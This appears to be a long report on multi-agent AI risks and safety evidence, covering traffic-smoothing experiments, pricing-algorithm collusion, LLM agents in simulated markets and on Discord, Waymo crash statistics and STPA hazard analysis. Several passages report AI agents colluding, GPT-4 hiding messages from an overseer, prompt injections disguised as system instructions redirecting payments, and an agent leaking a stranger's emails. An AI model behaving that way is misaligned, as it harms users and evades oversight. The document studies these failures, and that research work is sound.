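Language models have done poorly in games with a similar structure. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues that tested 15 models as agents sharing a fishing lake, a common pasture or an environment they could pollute. Even the most advanced models preserved the shared resource in only 54% of cases, and in the rest they used it until it collapsed.

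### Traffic waves on a ring road

In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres long, with no junctions or obstacles. The drivers kept to a steady 30 km/h, and at first the traffic flowed smoothly. Then a wave began to travel backwards through the line of cars. Some drivers almost had to stop, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front, according to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, a news item in the mathematics magazine *Plus*.

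Ordinary driving can start such a wave. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts a little late and brakes harder, and the one behind brakes harder still. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards. These disturbances grow if the density of cars is above a critical level and fade otherwise.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the test with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. One car could control its own speed while a person steered. The researchers let the waves run for at least 45 seconds, then tried one of three methods:

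- A program kept the car at a chosen average speed whenever that was safe.
- A trained human driver did the same.
- A second program estimated the average speed from the car's own recent speed.

The waves died down with all three. Fuel consumption was up to 40% lower, and the flow of cars up to 15% higher, than when waves were present.

The controlled car smooths traffic because it does not rush to catch the car in front. It lets a gap open, and when the car in front brakes, it can use up some of the gap instead of braking hard too. The first program starts to slow the car when the gap falls below

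*g* = *g*₀ + *v*²/(2*d*),

where *g*₀ is a fixed distance, *v* is the speed at which the car is closing in on the one ahead, and *d* is a rate of deceleration. If *d* is 1 m/s², for example, closing in at 4 m/s makes the car react 8 metres earlier than it would if both cars were moving at the same speed.

A trained person could also calm the traffic, so the benefit comes from the style of driving rather than from automation itself. But programming many cars to drive this way is much easier than training many people.

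*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review of this research, reports that the controlled car also reduced hard braking. This result is the most relevant to safety because hard braking can lead to rear-end collisions. However, each run lasted only 7 to 10 minutes, far too short to measure a crash rate.

The ring also made the task easier because nobody could overtake. On a motorway, other drivers may move into the gap the controlled car leaves. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville during an experiment with 100 automated vehicles. They found that a single vehicle driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced swings in speed and differences in speed between vehicles.

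This is encouraging evidence that the effect can occur in real traffic, but it comes from one vehicle and does not show how the effects of 100 vehicles add up. It is also harder to establish cause on an open road, where traffic can speed up or slow down for many other reasons. If one car can smooth the traffic behind it, a badly designed controller could presumably make waves worse, and a whole fleet might use the same controller.

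### Pricing programs

According to Hammond and colleagues, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs can learn to collude in simple simulated markets. The programs learned independently, by trial and error, and did not need to send each other messages.

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement by punishing price cuts. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns €100 a day if both charge a high price, and €20 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns €180 that day and the other earns nothing.

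If the other station never reacted, cutting the price would be profitable every day. But suppose its program responds to any cut with three days of low prices, and then both stations return to the high price. Over the four days, the station that made the cut earns €180 + 3 × €20 = €240, instead of the €400 it would have earned without the cut. A program that occasionally tries a cut and records its profits can learn that cuts lower its total profit. Retaliating is also worthwhile, because a station that kept its price high while the other's was low would earn nothing.

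The same kind of retaliation could help the two agents on the shared server. If they met every day and each answered flooding with flooding, both might learn restraint, which would benefit their users. Restraint between petrol stations, however, comes at their customers' expense.

High prices alone do not prove that programs have learned to punish price cuts. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. If, for example, one program always charges 25% more than the other, and the other always charges 1% less than the first, each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, and a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Neither seller profits from this runaway loop. Learning programs might also settle on a high price because they have not tried lower ones often enough. In a simulation, researchers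 can distinguish these explanations by forcing one program to cut its price and watching whether the other retaliates and whether the price later recovers.

How much the simulations reveal about real markets is disputed. Hammond and colleagues warn of a growing risk but acknowledge that most of the research is either speculative or uses simple settings, and that most pricing programs in use are relatively unsophisticated. A finding from one simulation also may not hold in a market with different rules. For example, Cartea and colleagues found in 2022 that larger steps between the permitted prices can obstruct collusion.

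Evidence from actual markets is harder to dismiss. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Assad and colleagues, in a 2020 study cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about 2 cents.

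Hammond and colleagues think these results strongly suggest collusion. The larger increase in markets with two stations fits this explanation, since one rival is easier to watch and punish than five. But the stations chose whether to adopt the programs, and those that did may have changed their business in other ways at the same time. The programs may also have raised margins by predicting demand better. Stations without local rivals provide a useful check, because they have nobody to collude with but better predictions should still raise their margins.

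Language models can collude as well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gonczarowski, Shorrer and Fish among the experiments that demonstrate collusion between two agents. Reading the agents' messages may not be enough to detect collusion. Hammond and colleagues describe a test by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4, in 26% of attempts, hid a message in ordinary text without an equally capable overseer catching it.

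### A simulated market with 400 agents

Bansal and colleagues built a much larger market, in which up to 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. All the customers and businesses were invented. A customer might want certain dishes at a restaurant with live music, for the lowest price. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers measured the customer's gain as

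*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of having the request met, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, an agent that buys a suitable one for $9 therefore gains its user $11. An agent that pays $8 at a restaurant without the live music loses its user $8.

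When the search provided the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gain very close to the maximum possible. The agents did worse with a more realistic search. Lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 reduced the total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. In the market for contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, an advantage of about 4.5 to 1. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that all models gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

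Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but it may make answering quickly more profitable for businesses than improving their service or lowering their prices. Bansal and colleagues warn of a race for speed, but their experiment does not show that one would develop, because the businesses in their market could not learn from experience.

Some businesses in the experiment tried to cheat by putting false claims in their descriptions, or text disguised as system instructions, such as a warning that all their competitors were under investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the cheating business.

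### Six agents on two chat servers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave up much of this control to get closer to ordinary use. For two weeks, they ran six agents on two servers of the chat service Discord. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the agents had email accounts and could keep notes from one conversation to the next. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail in order to find weaknesses, not to estimate how often failures occur. A single example is enough to show that a weakness exists.

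One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents did this for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly as much text as a short book. They also designed a procedure for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job that would check for new messages indefinitely. Daily usage was low, at fewer than 7,000 tokens, but nobody had told the agents when to stop.

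People can easily mistake the cause of such behaviour. In an earlier incident, an owner saw agents replying to each other, apparently without end, and shut one down in a panic. A person had actually been prompting them every few messages.

In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code in public to compare the two. Ash correctly described the mistake but did not intervene. The confusion lasted about six minutes, until Flux resolved it without help.

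The agents' actions also had effects beyond the two servers. When a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, Ash wiped its own email set-up with the researcher's approval, but the email remained in the online mailbox. Ash then wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" and accused it of stealing credentials.

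Many of the other failures involved one agent and one person, and would probably have occurred without any other agents present. For example, Ash gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Readers of studies like this may overestimate the risks from interaction between agents if they count every failure on a shared server as a failure of the group.

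### Comparisons, numbers and mixed groups

To show that interaction causes a failure, researchers have to change the interaction and keep the agents the same. The ring-road experiments come close, because the same drivers stayed on the same track when one car's behaviour changed. Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results, so they can say that longer lists reduced customers' gains. They suspect this happens because agents with longer lists contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers from them early and accept one. They could test this by making each agent wait until all the offers had arrived. Shapira and colleagues usually lacked such comparisons, so their cases show what can happen but give less evidence of why.

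A test with few agents can miss problems that occur only between certain pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Six agents form 15 pairs, while the roughly 1,200 that exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face could form 719,400. If one pair in 10,000 caused trouble, a test with six agents would have about a 0.15% chance of including such a pair, but the larger group would contain about 72. Even the 400 agents in the simulated market are few compared with the 2.6 million that registered on Moltbook in its first weeks.

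The agents in an experiment may also be too similar to one another, since roads and markets will contain agents from many companies. On one of the Discord servers every agent used Kimi K2.5, and on the other every agent used Claude Opus 4.6. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, argues that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents behave together, and calls for neutral environments where they could do so. Its essay relies mainly on hypothetical scenarios. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues, funded the essay.

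An experiment's artificial rules can hide remedies as well as dangers. A diner who got a bad meal from the restaurant that answered first might choose another next time or leave a poor review, but the simulated market did not include repeat visits. In the ring-road experiments, Stern and colleagues told drivers to close any gap that opened, so that the drivers would not smooth out the waves themselves. Without that instruction, the waves might have been weaker, leaving less for the controlled car to improve.

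Results from language models also go out of date quickly. The models in the simulated market already have successors, which may compare offers more carefully or find new ways to exploit each other. The market's software is public, so researchers can repeat the experiment with newer models. The Discord study is harder to repeat, because its results depended on what twenty people happened to try. The researchers also updated the software that ran its agents during the two weeks, to fix scheduled tasks that often failed to start.

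## Safety statistics from deployed systems

Experiments can show how agents fail, but city officials also need to know how often those failures will cause crashes on their streets. The usual measure is the crash rate, the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. To compare a robotaxi fleet with human drivers, researchers must first decide what counts as a crash and which human-driven miles make a fair comparison.

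### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The Waymo crash data comes from reports that NHTSA requires from every operator of such cars. The human rates come from police reports in the same areas and cover passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. All rates below are per million miles and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

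| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

The intervals are a rough calculation from Waymo's published figures. They account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human rates. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only about 3 Waymo crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Human drivers would be expected to have 58 such crashes over the same distance.

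Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 collisions with other vehicles at junctions that injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 404, a 96% reduction. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes with injuries, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by a Waymo team, had reported the same 96% reduction at junctions after 56.7 million miles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The reduction has held while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

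### How the human rate is calculated

Some streets are more dangerous than others, so Waymo adjusts the human rate to the places where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

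A fleet with 2.4 injury crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 50% below that of human drivers on the same streets, but only 14% below the city average. Waymo can't adjust for time of day the way it adjusts for location, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the missing adjustment makes them look worse than they are.

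NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Some correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report any alleged injury, but the national estimate may not fit every city.

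Another common error is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Americans had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the right human comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, and comparing a fleet's rate with that figure would make the fleet look worse than it is.

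The human average also includes old cars and drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, written with the insurer Swiss Re, that addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

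### The insurers' check

In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes.

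The comparison with human drivers depends on which incidents count as "of the kind that people report". Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents on public roads in that period, or 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06. But companies had to report even the slightest contact. Teoh and colleagues read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 incidents, which lowers the rate to 1.28 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate.

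These judgements are subjective, but the federal reports allow a partial check. Across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in about 16% of the incidents that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor to report. Counting every incident with police involvement would have raised their total from 159 to about 180. A similar increase for Waymo's driverless cars would reduce the 68% advantage to about 64%.

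The harder problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. In 512 crashes, a separate field on the form named a police agency, but the model classed 240 of them as too minor to report, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. The descriptions also affected which vehicle seemed to have hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised this in only 7. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they worked from the same kind of text.

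The two analyses also use very different human crash rates. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Both methods find that Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is lower than the human rate, by 90% in Waymo's analysis and about 76% in that of Teoh and colleagues.

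Estimates for smaller categories are much less certain. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher crash rate in Austin than for human drivers, but based on only two crashes. Their estimate for crashes involving cyclists was based on three, so the rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger data set now puts injuries to cyclists 86% below the human rate, but Teoh and colleagues' data are too limited to confirm or contradict that figure.

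### Empty cars, towed cars and new rules

An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure in a crash. In Jang's comparison, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among robotaxis carrying passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. That part of the gap reflects the benefit of putting fewer people at risk, not driving skill.

Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its advantage is as large in airbag crashes as in injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of its overall result.

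Towing is a poor measure of crash severity for a similar reason. Operators tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving by itself, and a broken sensor may be enough to prevent that. In 791 of the federal crash reports that Jang examined, only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, although the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference. The evidence so far therefore points weakly against some critics' suspicion that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause others to hit them.

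Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. Since 16 June 2025, operators have not had to report some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. Waymo (2025) points out that they must still report a minor crash if their own car struck something, but not if another vehicle struck it. No data on human drivers are collected under that rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with theirs. A fall in the number of federal reports after that date would not show that the cars had become safer.

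Even the best of this evidence covers only Waymo, and it doesn't show that competitors' cars are safe. Other operators have to report their crashes but not the miles they drive, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often their cars crash.

### How much driving a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive tens of millions of miles without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. If a fleet's true rate is *r* fatal crashes per mile, its chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

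*r* < 3/*n*.

American drivers have had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 214 to 273 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than theirs.

The distance needed is shorter when the comparison is local. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash and excludes freeways. Showing that automated vehicles match it would take 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

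Waymo vehicles had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles examined. The upper bound on their fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Average human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record, so it is weak evidence that Waymo vehicles are safer.

With 271.3 million miles, a claim about deaths comes within reach, but it depends on how many of the roughly three crashes in Waymo's most serious category were fatal:

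| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Only the first two bounds are below the human rate of 2.2. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result. It also leaves a crash out of the most serious category until it obtains the police report, so the count for that category could rise.

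The calculation assumes that the fleet's rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software. If one version drives 10 million miles without a fatal crash before the next replaces it, the upper bound on that version's rate is 30 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Fatal crashes are too rare to show whether an update is safe, so a company has to rely on tests and more frequent events such as minor collisions.

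### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's crash rate includes only crashes in which its car made contact with something. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash is not counted. Waymo excludes these crashes because police databases also leave out vehicles that made no contact. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out crashes that a robotaxi could well cause by stopping in an unusual place.

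The crash rate does not include cars that block a street without causing a crash. *Waymo’s Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars received 124 tickets for obstructing traffic and 589 for parking in the city in 2024. Waymo's driverless cars covered 13.5 million miles there that year, which gives about 9 obstruction tickets per million miles, compared with 1.4 crashes serious enough to report. Some of the tickets may have gone to cars with test drivers, and officers can only ticket obstructions they see. There is no comparable rate for human taxi drivers.

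Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) reports that the magazine Fast Company obtained the San Francisco Traffic Management Center's data on stalled robotaxis. Futurism concludes that the cars are draining public resources "at an alarming rate". Such records help identify streets where robotaxis often get stuck, but they don't support that conclusion by themselves because they lack a comparison with human drivers' broken-down and badly parked cars.

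City records also miss most short stops. In the December blackout, Waymo counted about 38 stops for every incident the city recorded. The counts differ partly by definition, since Waymo counts a three-minute wait at a quiet corner as a stop, but probably nobody calls the city about it. The city's records were also least complete when the problem was worst, because its staff were overloaded.

The number of stops is a poor measure of how much disruption they caused. Stalled Waymos blocked city buses as well as other vehicles on 4 July 2026, The Frisc reported. A robotaxi that holds up a bus with 50 passengers for ten minutes delays them by a combined 500 minutes, compared with ten minutes for a driver alone in a car. There is no easy way to put a price on the roadside help that police and firefighters have given Waymo, according to Local News Matters. The time that dispatchers spent on Waymo's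 hotline during the blackout is one of the few burdens that anyone has measured.

### Testimony and collected incidents

Fire crews and dispatchers can report problems that no crash database contains, such as a robotaxi blocking a street that a fire engine needed to enter. Their accounts establish that such problems occur and often explain how. But they don't establish how often, because people remember and report the calls that went wrong, and firefighters have no reason to count the robotaxis that pulled over correctly.

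The same caution applies to a CNN investigation published in June 2026. According to SFist (2026), CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. These sources described hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency crews or drove into flooded streets.

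Like the count of school bus violations, this count includes only incidents that someone saw, so dividing it by Waymo's mileage would not show how often they occur. If the allegations are true, the count is a minimum, and it may include both cars that hesitated and cars that endangered road crews. The collection is more useful as a list of situations to examine. A week before it appeared, Waymo had suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places to review how its cars handle construction zones, after a rider said that one had driven through an active work zone.

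### Reports about medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in which a medical device may have played a part, including devices that use AI. Manufacturers must file reports in certain cases, and doctors and patients may file them voluntarily. The agency warns that a report does not prove the device caused the harm.

Suppose a hospital's software for marking possible strokes on brain scans fails to mark one, and the patient is left disabled. The software may have missed a visible stroke, but the scan may also have been blurred, the doctor may have seen the stroke anyway and been delayed by something else, or treatment may have come too late to help. An incident report would look much the same in each case. An investigator can't find the cause without the scan, the software's output and a timeline of what the staff did. Researchers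 have to compare similar patients treated with and without the software to find out whether it helps patients overall.

Counts of reports are no substitute for that comparison. Twenty reports about software that has read two million scans amount to 10 per million, while five reports about software that has read 10,000 scans amount to 500 per million. Many errors also produce no report. A collision usually leaves visible damage, but if the software misses a small tumour and the doctor agrees with it, the hospital may not learn of the mistake for years and may then record it as an ordinary missed diagnosis.

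### Weighing fewer injuries against new costs

A robotaxi fleet can injure fewer people per mile than human drivers and still make a city worse off in other ways. Suppose the fleet avoids *a* injury crashes per million miles but blocks traffic for *b* more minutes than human drivers would. If one injury crash is as bad as *K* blocked minutes, the fleet does more good than harm on these two counts when

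*aK* > *b*.

Teoh and colleagues' figures give an *a* of about 1.2. If *b* were 600, the fleet would be worth having as long as an injury crash is worse than 500 blocked minutes, and most people would probably accept that trade. They might not if a few of those minutes kept an ambulance from a patient, so such minutes should count for much more than the rest in *b*.

The fleet's effect on the number of crashes in a city also depends on how much human driving it replaces. At a crash rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, each robotaxi mile has a fifth of the risk of a human-driven mile. Crashes increase if the fleet drives more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaces. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the train replaces no driving, so that trip adds a little risk even if the robotaxi drives well. Waymo mistakenly argues that its service could increase the number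 of crashes only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%, because its crash rate is more than 80% lower.

Crashes on trips without passengers also count towards a fleet's effect on safety. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside. If the fleet drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, and each passenger mile replaced a mile in a private car, an 80% lower crash rate per mile would reduce crashes by only 60%. Human taxis also drive empty between passengers, so empty miles would reduce the benefit less if the fleet mainly replaced taxis.

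Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles by month, by place and by whether a person was supervising the car. Weighing the burden on a city would also require the miles driven without passengers, a survey of how riders would otherwise have travelled, and the time public employees spend on stuck cars. The most important data would be the time, place and length of every stop that blocks traffic, any bus or emergency vehicle it delayed, and a sample of the same data for human drivers. Waymo could supply much of this data for its own stops now, since it has already counted its stops during the blackout.

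## Hazard analysis and safety cases for a whole deployment

Crash rates and records of blocked streets are available only once a fleet is in use. Before then, a machine's manufacturer and the organisation deploying it have to work out what could go wrong, which engineers call hazard analysis. They may then present the result in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

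### Safety as a problem of control

Traditional hazard analysis divides a machine into parts, examines how each could fail, and combines the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, point out that this works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. They give the example of a car rental company in Washington State whose cars had an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars because the ferry was moving them. The cars could not drive off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

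Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and air traffic controllers enforce this limit by giving instructions and watching what happens. An accident becomes possible when nobody enforces such a limit adequately, whether or not a part breaks. In this theory, a controller can be a person, a piece of software, a company or a regulator.

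A controller chooses commands using a process model, its picture of the thing it controls, which it updates using feedback. If the model is wrong, a sensible rule can produce a disastrous command. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains the crash of the Mars Polar Lander this way. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, the software received a false touchdown signal, and it switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had expected the legs to produce false signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

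### A hospital robot in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this view to a design before an accident happens. In a hypothetical example, hospital robots carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. When a robot can't tell whether it can get past an obstacle, it asks a remote assistant, who can order it to proceed, back up or hold its position.

The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people concerned want to prevent. Here these are an injury and a patient's missed treatment. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise describing states of the whole system that its designers can influence. "Brake failure" is a cause of a hazard rather than a hazard, and "the robot is in a corridor" does not qualify either, because the robot has to use corridors to do its job. Three hazards that do qualify are:

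- Collision: the robot is too close to a person to stop in time.
- Blocked route: the robot leaves too little room for a hospital bed to pass.
- Late medicine: the robot still has a medicine on board when the patient needs it.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the robot must leave room for a bed to pass". A further constraint applies if that one fails. If the robot blocks a route, someone must be able to clear the route before the robot delays an emergency team.

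In the second step, the analysts draw who controls what and what feedback each controller receives:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital manager | Remote assistants | Staffing levels, rules for using the robots | Monthly figures on deliveries |
| Remote assistant | Robot's software | Proceed, back up, hold | Front camera, position on a map |
| Robot's software | Motors and brakes | Drive, steer, brake | Laser scanner, wheel sensors |
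| Ward staff | Robot | Stop button | What they see and hear |

The drawing exposes a gap. Ward staff hear the emergency alarm, but neither the assistant nor the robot receives it.

The third step takes each command and asks how it could cause a hazard. There are four forms of unsafe control action, shown here for the order to hold:

| How the order goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant lets the robot proceed while nurses wheel a bed across its path | Collision |
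| Given wrongly | The assistant orders a hold while the robot is in a doorway | Blocked route |
| Given at the wrong time | The assistant orders a hold only after the robot has entered a narrow corridor | Blocked route |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The assistant ends the hold before the bed has passed, or keeps the robot waiting for half an hour with an urgent antibiotic | Collision or late medicine |

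In the last step, the analysts look for scenarios that explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, or why a safe command would not take effect. Suppose a patient's heart stops, and a cleaner's trolley is just inside the door of the room. A robot enters the doorway, detects the trolley and sends the assistant a question. The assistant sees the trolley on the front camera but not the door frame, and orders a hold. Then the emergency team arrives behind the robot. The assistant notices the mistake and orders the robot to back up. Although every part has worked as specified, the robot stays in the doorway because its software forbids it to drive towards people.

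Even a correct answer could come too late. Suppose the robot asks for help when the alarm sounds, and the team arrives 60 seconds later. If the request waits 40 seconds for a free assistant, the assistant takes 15 seconds to answer, and the robot needs 10 seconds to move, the doorway is clear only after 65 seconds.

The analysts can derive two design requirements from these scenarios:

1. The robot must not enter a doorway until it has room to leave on the other side.
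2. One member of the ward staff must be able to release the brakes and push the robot clear within 10 seconds, without a remote assistant or a network connection.

The brake release is a new command, so the analysts have to repeat the steps. If a nurse releases the brakes on a ramp, a loaded robot could roll into a patient. The designers might therefore make the release work only while someone is gripping a handle.

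### Broken parts and insufficient functions

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start from the components, listing the ways each can fail and the effects of each failure. They would find that a worn brake could let the robot roll away and that a dead radio could cut it off from the assistant. They could easily miss the hold in the doorway, because the camera, radio, software and brakes all work in that scenario.

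INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, presents FMEA as a method for finding unreliability that isn't dangerous, and STPA as a method for finding dangers that exist even when everything works reliably. This slightly understates what FMEA can find, since a worn brake is both unreliable and unsafe. When parts wear out at a known rate, engineers can also use FMEA to estimate how often to expect a failure. STPA can include broken parts in its scenarios, but it does not estimate how often they break.

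Estimates for single parts can still mislead. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also cut the power to the system meant to remove the smoke.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards that arise without a fault, either because a function is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Uber's software in Tempe was not good enough in this sense because it did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The hospital robot could have a similar weakness if its laser scanner sat at ankle height, because the scanner might work perfectly and still miss a tray table that juts out at chest height.

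STPA could reveal the scanner's weakness too, as a reason the software would give an unsafe command to drive. It has a wider scope because it also covers commands from assistants and managers. But engineers who know exactly which conditions make a scanner fail may learn more from studying those conditions than from drawing another control diagram.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A list of hazards doesn't show that anyone has dealt with them. A safety case makes claims about the system, provides evidence, and gives arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For the hospital robot, part of it might read:

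- Claim: on the four wards that use them, the robots do not seriously delay emergency teams.
- Argument: a robot enters a doorway only when it can leave on the other side, and if one gets stuck anyway, ward staff can quickly push it clear.
- Evidence: records of doorway tests, and 200 drills in which a nurse pushed the robot clear within 10 seconds every time.

With no failures in 200 drills, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. That bound applies only to conditions like those in the drills. If trained nurses did all the drills during the day, the safety case must include a reason to expect the same result from a temporary nurse working alone at night. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published safety case template for AI because it gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument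 for why that evidence is enough.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted them after their own disasters. Regulators set goals and left companies to show how they met them, because detailed rules might lag behind the technology.

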